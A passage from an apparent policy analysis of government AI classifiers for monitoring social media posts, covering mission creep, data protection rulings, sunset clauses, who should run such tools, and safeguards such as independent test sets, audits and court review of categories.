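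On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre could consolidate work now spread across departments, and that it is still unclear what powers it will have to disrupt disinformation. As mayor of Greater Manchester, Burnham criticised the lack of support for businesses during the pandemic, and according to Big Brother Watch, the Rapid Response Unit monitored him for it.

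France's model is narrower. Its agency Viginum acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. Its deputy head told Martin's publication that the agency doesn't investigate domestic speakers or rule on whether individual claims are true. A category based on who runs an account and how they run it is much harder to extend to critics of the government than one based on falsehood.

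### When a flag costs someone a visa

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting an AI-assisted review of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The department was looking for people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the US lists as terrorist. It could revoke their visas, so they may have to leave the country even if their posts stay online.

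The department doesn't appear to have published an error rate. If software reviewed 50,000 accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of them, 500 students would come under suspicion. An official might clear most of them, but quotation, sarcasm and anger about a war are easy to misread as support for a terrorist group.

The number of people under review has grown as well. In August 2025 the department told the Associated Press that it continuously vets all US visa holders, more than 55 million people. That December it began requiring applicants for skilled-worker visas to make their social media profiles public, as it already did with students.

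The main ruling came in *AAUP v Rubio*, a case brought by two academic associations. After a trial, Judge William Young of the federal court in Boston held on 30 September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the two associations. If the government worsens a covered member's immigration status, the court will presume retaliation unless the government shows otherwise.

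The ruling is strong on deportation but gives little guidance on software. Judge Young didn't decide whether a government may use AI to read visa holders' posts. An immigration official testified that his team had worked through more than 5,000 names and written between 100 and 200 reports. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel, so analysts working largely from a private blacklist had done much of the selecting.

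Three trade unions challenged the monitoring in October 2025, arguing that it had led their members to delete posts or stop writing them. They have to overcome *Laird v Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that people couldn't sue over the US Army's surveillance of lawful political activity merely because its existence made them afraid to speak. Someone who loses a visa has a much clearer injury, so American law tends to let people sue only after the most serious of the five changes has happened.

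### Purpose limitation and the German police ruling

The purpose limitation rule in European data protection law is aimed at this kind of spread. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers the link between the old and new purposes, how it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist.

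The rule works best against new recipients. A media authority that collected posts to enforce youth protection law would struggle to show that building an intelligence file is a compatible purpose. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adds a stricter requirement, which it compared in 2012 to a double door. The sender needs a legal power to hand data over, and the recipient needs its own power to obtain it. But German intelligence laws let other authorities report signs of extremism, and sometimes require them to. A transfer from KIVI could therefore be lawful even though media law doesn't mention it.

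Purpose limitation has large gaps elsewhere. It governs personal data rather than software, so an authority that retrains its classifier and collects fresh posts for a newly stated purpose isn't reusing data. It also does little to restrict the classifier's thresholds. EU law generally treats statistics as a compatible purpose, which helps FARO, even for the lawful opinions in its wide layer. A legislature can also authorise an incompatible use if that is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by listing purposes, including detecting crime, that automatically count as compatible.

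The German court went beyond purpose limitation in its ruling of 16 February 2023 on automated police data analysis. Under a state law, police in Hesse used a system built on software from the American company Palantir to link and search their databases thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use information about them. It struck down Hamburg's provision and left Hesse's in force with restrictions until the end of September 2023.

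The court's main point was that data analysis can intrude on people's rights separately from data collection. Police may hold every record lawfully and still learn something new and intimate by combining them. The seriousness of the intrusion depends on how much data the software uses, what kind, and what the software can do with it. The court saw particular dangers in self-learning systems. If a law permits far-reaching analysis, police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, from a sufficiently specific danger. The legislature can set a lower threshold if it narrows the data and the methods, but it must make the essential choices itself.

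A classifier that only scores public posts is a milder case, and a court could well accept broader rules for it. The ruling becomes much more relevant when someone links the flags to police files, travel records or a person's earlier posts, because the agency is then assessing the person. On the court's reasoning, the public nature of each post wouldn't be enough to justify that analysis.

### Expiry dates and fresh authorisation

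A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. France included one in a law it passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, which allowed a trial of software that scans live video at large events. A decree listed eight things the software was allowed to detect, such as abandoned objects and crowd surges, and the law banned facial recognition. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025.

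An official evaluation found that the software did fairly well at spotting people in prohibited areas but poorly at spotting abandoned objects. Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, in a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put another extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The expiry date forced the government to keep defending the system in public after an unflattering evaluation, though it didn't end the system.

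Lawmakers can also expand a power when they renew it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, has had expiry dates since 2008. Lawmakers who fear being blamed for the next attack rarely let such a power lapse, and Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 act also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help.

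An expiry date also comes too late to deal with changes made before it. Canada's directive on automated decisions handles these better because it requires departments to update their published impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. For a classifier, that would mean an update in the month someone added a new category. The British unit's reviews are even more frequent, but the unit conducts them itself. Germany's draft section 109a requires yearly reports and has no expiry date.

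In November 2026, after a contentious debate, Germany's federal parliament openly widened the powers of the intelligence services, passing a fundamental reform of intelligence law that included new AI powers. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* that the urgency of the security situation serves as a "magic formula" that excuses the reform from established standards for responsible state decision-making. They also find it hard to understand why lawmakers restrained the foreign and domestic services differently, since the domestic service deserves the stricter control.

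They may well be right, and a public vote doesn't make a power proportionate. But they could make their case because they had a text to read. The reform also shows how a legal change at one agency can alter the effect of another agency's existing data sharing. If a media authority sends links to a service that later gets better tools for analysing them, each link can reveal more about its author, even though the media authority has changed nothing.

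### Telling creep from growth

Comparing what an authority was set up to do with what it does now is a better test for mission creep than counting the posts it flags. The count may double because people write twice as many threats, or because the authority hired staff to do the same job faster.

| Change | Evidence of creep | Evidence of growth only |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | The labelling guide gains a harm that the original mandate didn't cover | Engineers add new slang for a harm already in the guide |
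| Thresholds | The authority lowers the score without testing or recording the effect on innocent posts | Flags rise while the score and the software stay the same |
| Data | Searches move from public posts to closed groups without new authority | The same search covers similar public pages on another platform |
| Recipients | An agency with a different job starts receiving flags | Prosecutors receive more cases of the same crimes |
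| Consequences | Officials use counts or reading lists to penalise people | Staff make more referrals after the same review |

By this test, most of KIVI's known expansion looks like growth. Its operators added platforms and found more potential violations, while the job stayed roughly the same. It would be creep if flags went to intelligence services for the services' own purposes, or if operators searched closed groups before section 109a takes effect. Britain's move from elections to lockdown policy is harder to justify, at least where the reports covered opinion. The American visa reviews are clearly a heavier use of people's posts, but secrecy isn't the main complaint because the government announced parts of the policy itself.

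To apply the test properly, an outsider needs dated copies of the labelling guide, the thresholds, the data sources and the list of recipients. The current versions alone don't show how the system has changed.

Some cases will stay ambiguous even with good records. Klecker describes a study of thousands of social media posts that Baden-Württemberg's media authority published for the 2026 state election. The authority used its own AI tool to find and transcribe videos from selected accounts every day. Studying an election campaign is reasonable for a media authority, and the study itself penalized no one. But the same work would look very different if the selected accounts later appeared on KIVI's search list.

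## Who should build, run and check the classifier

For its election study, Baden-Württemberg's media authority chose the accounts, ran the software and published the findings. A government can also divide these jobs among a ministry, a regulator, a contractor and the platforms. This division affects the classifier's quality and largely determines who is accountable for a wrong flag.

### The case for a state classifier

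Platforms can't read billions of posts by hand, so software will sort them whatever governments decide. If a company runs the software, a speaker can rely only on the terms of service and whatever rights a statute gives her. A public body must also answer to courts, a parliament and, in many countries, anyone who requests its records. Members of Thuringia's parliament got official confirmation that KIVI runs on Amazon's servers by asking their government, but legislators can't put parliamentary questions to TikTok. These powers are of little use if an authority keeps no figures, as in Berlin, but a legislature can order it to start keeping them.

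Commercial software also works badly in many languages. Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025), which collects discussions among the group's members, traces the problem to training data that is mostly in English. The errors get worse when a crisis breaks out somewhere with little data. In one case, automated translation turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands. A government whose voters speak a small language may have more reason to fix such errors than a company, which may see little profit in it. LionGuard 2's results support this argument in Singlish, where it beat its commercial rivals by a wide margin, but it did worse than Google's filter in Tamil.

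Regulators need their own measurements too, because otherwise they have to rely on a platform's figures to judge how well it handles illegal content. The Home Office built its 2018 classifier partly to test the companies' claim that automatic detection was impossible. But the need for independent measurements supports sampling and counting posts much more than it supports removing them.

Software can also spare staff some distressing material, as KIVI does by blurring it. The explanatory notes to the German states' draft rule, in *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law* (2025), give staff protection as one reason to allow such tools. These tools reduce staff's exposure to each item, but software that finds more violent videos also gives staff more to check, so their total exposure could still rise.

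One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussions thought that refusing to use shared databases of harmful content probably carried larger human rights risks than using them, especially for children. This argument is convincing for known abuse images, because hardly anyone disputes what they are, but less so for hate speech, where people often disagree about what counts.

### The case against

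A government that runs a classifier may end up judging speech about itself. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), recorded that ministers agreed the subjects that the Counter Disinformation Unit covered and the specific monitoring categories within each. The politicians whose policies people were criticising therefore helped choose what analysts looked for. Even a minister acting in good faith may find much of the criticism misleading after defending a policy for months.

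Platforms have biases too, but a speaker removed from one can often post on another, and a platform can't prosecute her. If every platform receives flags from the same state classifier, she may be wrongly flagged on all of them.

The second objection is that platforms comply without testing the government's claim. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. Platforms removed many more of the posts OBERAXE reported after a priority notice than after an ordinary one, and X blocked Celine Baumgarten's video in little over an hour. But Instagram left the same video up, and X refused eSafety's first request about Chris Elston's post. Removal rates don't show whether anyone at the company read the post carefully before deciding.

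A platform can have good reasons to stop checking a trusted sender's notices. The Central Bank of Ireland is a trusted flagger under the Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its notices about scams priority. Its staff can presumably recognize a fraudulent investment offer, and a moderator who has agreed with 200 such notices will probably not examine the next one closely. That habit works well until the sender starts flagging content on a subject it understands less. Small platforms may never have checked at all because, as the Global Network Initiative points out, they have less capacity to review the material behind the signals that others share with them.

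The objection is strongest when an official sends a notice about disputed speech to a small recipient, and weakest when the classifier's output never leaves the authority.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who defines the harm | Who operates the software | Who decides | Who pays | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry, as with FARO | The ministry, within its legal mandate | The ministry, on a supplier's technology | The ministry on what to report, the platform on removal | Taxpayers | A minister, who can point to the platform |
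| A regulator at a distance from government, as with KIVI | Legislatures, with the regulator interpreting the law | The regulators jointly | The regulator's staff | Households, through the broadcasting levy | The regulator, in court more than in parliament |
| A contractor that analyses posts for an authority | The authority on paper, the contractor in much of the detail | The contractor | The authority, relying on the contractor's analysis | Taxpayers, under a contract | The authority, though the contractor may know more about the cause |
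| A platform tool that the state accredits | Parliament, with a regulator's standards for the software | The platform | The platform | The platform | The platform, the developer and the regulator, each for a part |

A ministry has the clearest line of responsibility because one politician is in charge and can lose her job, but it also has the worst conflict of interest. Letting a ministry run the classifier is fairly safe for counting posts if it publishes its method, but much less safe for choosing which criticism of the government to refer to a platform.

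Hiring a contractor doesn't relieve an authority of legal responsibility. European data protection law treats a company that handles data on an authority's instructions as a processor, and the authority remains answerable for the purpose and legal basis of the processing. But the contractor may be the only one who can explain a mistake, so the authority needs a contract that gives it the logs, the test results and every past version of the software, including after the contract ends. It should avoid paying per flag, which would reward the contractor for lowering the threshold for flagging content.

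When a company has to install an accredited tool, the developer can tell a wrongly blocked speaker that its software passed the test, the regulator can say it never looked at her post, and the company can say it had to install the software. All three answers would be true, but none would help her. Britain's scheme leaves the company to handle her complaint. The Global Network Initiative's members also worried that companies could bargain with governments by offering or withholding moderation features. For example, a company might accept a doubtful tool to avoid a dispute over something it cares about more.

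### Staatsferne and its limits

*Staatsferne* ("distance from the state") is the German constitutional principle that keeps governments from controlling broadcasting and its regulators. It is partly a response to the Nazi regime's use of radio. In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a federally controlled television company. In 2014 the court limited politicians and officials to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a public broadcaster.

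The media authorities follow the same principle. Churches, trade unions and other groups send members to many of their governing bodies. A share of the household broadcasting levy funds the authorities, so a minister can't easily punish them by cutting their budgets. State governments can generally check only whether an authority obeys the law, and can't tell it which posts to pursue.

This is a serious protection against a minister who wants a critic's name on KIVI's search list. It does less to prevent an authority's own mistakes, and it weakens one of the usual remedies for them, because parliament can't fairly blame a minister for the actions of an authority she can't instruct.

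Running a classifier jointly further complicates accountability. North Rhine-Westphalia's authority sees it as an advantage that KIVI lets all 14 authorities work together on posts of unknown origin. When KIVI can't assign a case to one authority, several are jointly responsible under an agreement between them, according to the privacy notice of the Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz, the authority in Rhineland-Palatinate.

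Distance from the state can reduce outside supervision. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a specialist supervisor oversees data protection at the media authority instead of the state's data protection commissioner. She is independent, but her office is organisationally part of the authority she supervises. According to Datenschutzaufsicht bei der Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2025), the office has one full-time post, with an outside lawyer as deputy. In the year to May 2025, she again had to postpone audits that were not prompted by a complaint.

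The supervisor received 32 new complaints that year, none against the media authority. That is weak evidence of good practice, since few people know that KIVI has collected their posts. In 2022 a court in Düsseldorf had also criticised how hard it was to recognise the supervisor as a separate body. She now has her own logo and website.

### What data protection regulators have done

The ICO began looking into Britain's disinformation unit after *The Telegraph* reported on 6 June 2023 that the unit was monitoring people's social media posts. The regulator closed the case on 2 August, eight days after the technology department's last reply. It noted that the unit had a privacy notice, an impact assessment, an internal policy and a contract with the outside company that helped with its analysis. It also accepted that the unit focused on broad narratives and anonymised personal data where possible.

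The ICO's letter describes a check of paperwork, based on information the department provided. It doesn't mention inspecting the unit's records or testing whether its analysts were right about which claims were false. Data protection law could support a tougher inquiry, since it requires personal data to be accurate, and an official report that wrongly links a named person to disinformation might breach that requirement. The ICO reserved the right to reopen the case.

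An earlier ICO investigation found faults in the Cabinet Office's social media monitoring, which began in April 2018 to learn how government messages were received and to identify false claims. The Cabinet Office carried out no impact assessment until January 2019, and that assessment had several gaps. It published no privacy notice until December 2019, 20 months after the monitoring began. The ICO took no formal enforcement action because it found a lawful basis for the monitoring and thought the later safeguards were appropriate.

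One of those safeguards was a freedom of information exemption for the department's reports on influencers. The exemption shields the people in the reports from publicity, but it also makes it harder for them to discover that the reports exist. It is odd to count this as a safeguard unless those people have another way to find out.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Lower Saxony (LfD Niedersachsen) was much more critical of KIVI in his activity report for 2025. He had the impression that the media authorities were searching the internet unconstitutionally, because they looked for illegal content on almost every social network without any prior suspicion. He also questioned whether this was their job, since media authorities supervise the providers of services, while many of the posts come from individual users, and detecting crimes is primarily a matter for the police.

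The commissioner acknowledged that his knowledge of how KIVI works was limited and that he hadn't fully audited it, so his view carries less weight than a formal finding. It is also a problem that a data protection authority knows so little about a tool that regulators across the country have used since 2022.

His intervention had some effect. He reports intensive talks with the media authorities and state governments, which he says have already made adjustments. The states' broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission der Länder) had also accepted the need for legal limits in its *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen* (2025), because the area is sensitive for fundamental rights. But the June 2026 draft of section 109a still allows searches without prior suspicion, so it doesn't meet the commissioner's main objection.

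### What national auditors can add

National audit offices can examine whether the software does what the public paid for, which data protection regulators tend not to do. Audit offices can usually demand internal records, and they report to parliament without waiting for a complaint.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used, and only three met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. A year earlier, the US Government Accountability Office asked federal agencies about face recognition. Of 14 law enforcement agencies that used systems belonging to others, such as states or private companies, 13 did not know which ones their staff were using.

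Neither audit covered a content classifier, but both offices found faults that an individual appeal would be unlikely to expose. A similar audit of FARO could compare the ministry's published totals with the logs and check how many items staff actually reviewed. Auditors would be less useful in deciding whether a joke was hateful, and they shouldn't make that judgment. Their reports also often arrive years after a system starts, and governments may ignore the recommendations.

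### The EU AI Act

The explanatory notes to section 109a state that the EU's AI Act applies to AI-based monitoring tools, but don't specify which of its duties apply. Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, welfare benefits and policing, but not content monitoring as such.

A state classifier could still qualify through the entries on law enforcement. One covers software that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, and another covers software that profiles people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Both apply when the police or comparable bodies use the software, or somebody else uses it on their behalf. They would probably cover a tool that combined a person's posts to estimate whether she was dangerous, but not one that only scored individual posts.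 The migration entries would also cover software that assesses the security risk of someone applying for a visa, so the EU would treat a system like the American visa reviews much more strictly than KIVI.

KIVI is therefore probably not high-risk at present. The notes to section 109a rule out profiling, and the draft bans searches based on a particular person's data. But the more the media authorities answer the commissioner's objection by defending the search for crimes as part of their own job, the more they resemble the law enforcement bodies to which those entries apply.

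If a classifier is high-risk, its developer must document it, test its accuracy, control the quality of its training data, and build in logging and human oversight. A public authority must assess the classifier's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must register it. Law enforcement entries go into a non-public part of the register. A person can ask for an explanation of the classifier's role in a decision that significantly affects her.

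These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in service, unless the design of those systems changes significantly before then. It isn't obvious when repeated retraining adds up to such a change.

Germany also has to decide who would enforce the Act against a state regulator. According to die medienanstalten (2026), the media authorities' joint body, the federal government's bill gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency and leaves the states responsible only for media companies' journalism and advertising. The Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), Berlin's data protection commissioner, published an objection that federal supervision of AI is unconstitutional where state authorities use the AI for the states' own tasks.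 Media regulation is one of those tasks. The bill was still under discussion in June 2026.

### Which safeguard catches which fault

An independent test set would show whether a classifier is less accurate than its operator claims or treats some groups worse than others. Someone outside the authority would collect and label the texts, keep them secret and run every new version of the classifier on them. The set should contain many lawful posts that look suspicious, such as news reports and quoted slurs.

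The test set would have to be fairly large. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of lawful posts about one group and 2% about another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers need about 2,300 lawful posts for each group, or roughly 28,000 for the 12 target groups in FARO's scheme. If three people each spent a minute labelling every post, the work would take 1,400 hours in total, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Detecting a difference between 1% and 5% would take only about 300 posts per group.

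Section 109a would require tests, but not an outside tester or a set measure of accuracy. The authorities would settle the details in a joint statute. According to the notes in *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law*, that statute could specify areas of use and categories of search criteria, so it would be a natural place to require an independent test. Even a good test set wouldn't reveal a biased keyword list, because it shows how the classifier treats the posts it receives, not how officials chose those posts.

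Publishing the share of flags that staff confirm would show whether the classifier sends them mostly innocent posts. A sudden fall in that share for one category could reveal that somebody had lowered the threshold for flagging. But a manager who wants a better figure can press staff to confirm more flags, so the authority should also publish how reviewers handle lawful posts planted to test them.

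Neither of these safeguards would catch a category that is wider than the law allows, because software can apply a bad definition accurately. Having a court approve new categories could catch this problem. American surveillance law offers a partial model. Under Section 702, a special court reviews the government's categories of intelligence and its procedures each year, but does not approve each target. In 2011, the court found parts of the procedures unlawful after learning that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and the agency had to change them.

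That court usually hears only from the government, which is a poor way to test a definition of hate speech. A judge reviewing a content category would need the labelling guide, a sample of borderline posts and a lawyer to argue for speakers. The court should review only new or wider categories. If engineers needed a judge's approval to cover every new insult, the authority would soon be using an outdated classifier or bypassing the court.

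A complaints body with the power to order retraining would catch faults that individual appeals leave in place, such as a classifier removing posts by 30 people who quoted the same slur. A partial precedent comes from the private sector, where in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. A settlement barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them.

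Because retraining can also make a model worse, the body should be able to suspend a category until the classifier passes the independent test. Officials could still read posts and act on complaints in the meantime. EU data protection regulators can already restrict or ban a public body's processing of personal data, but only for a breach of data protection law, and wrongly labelling a joke as hateful may not be one.
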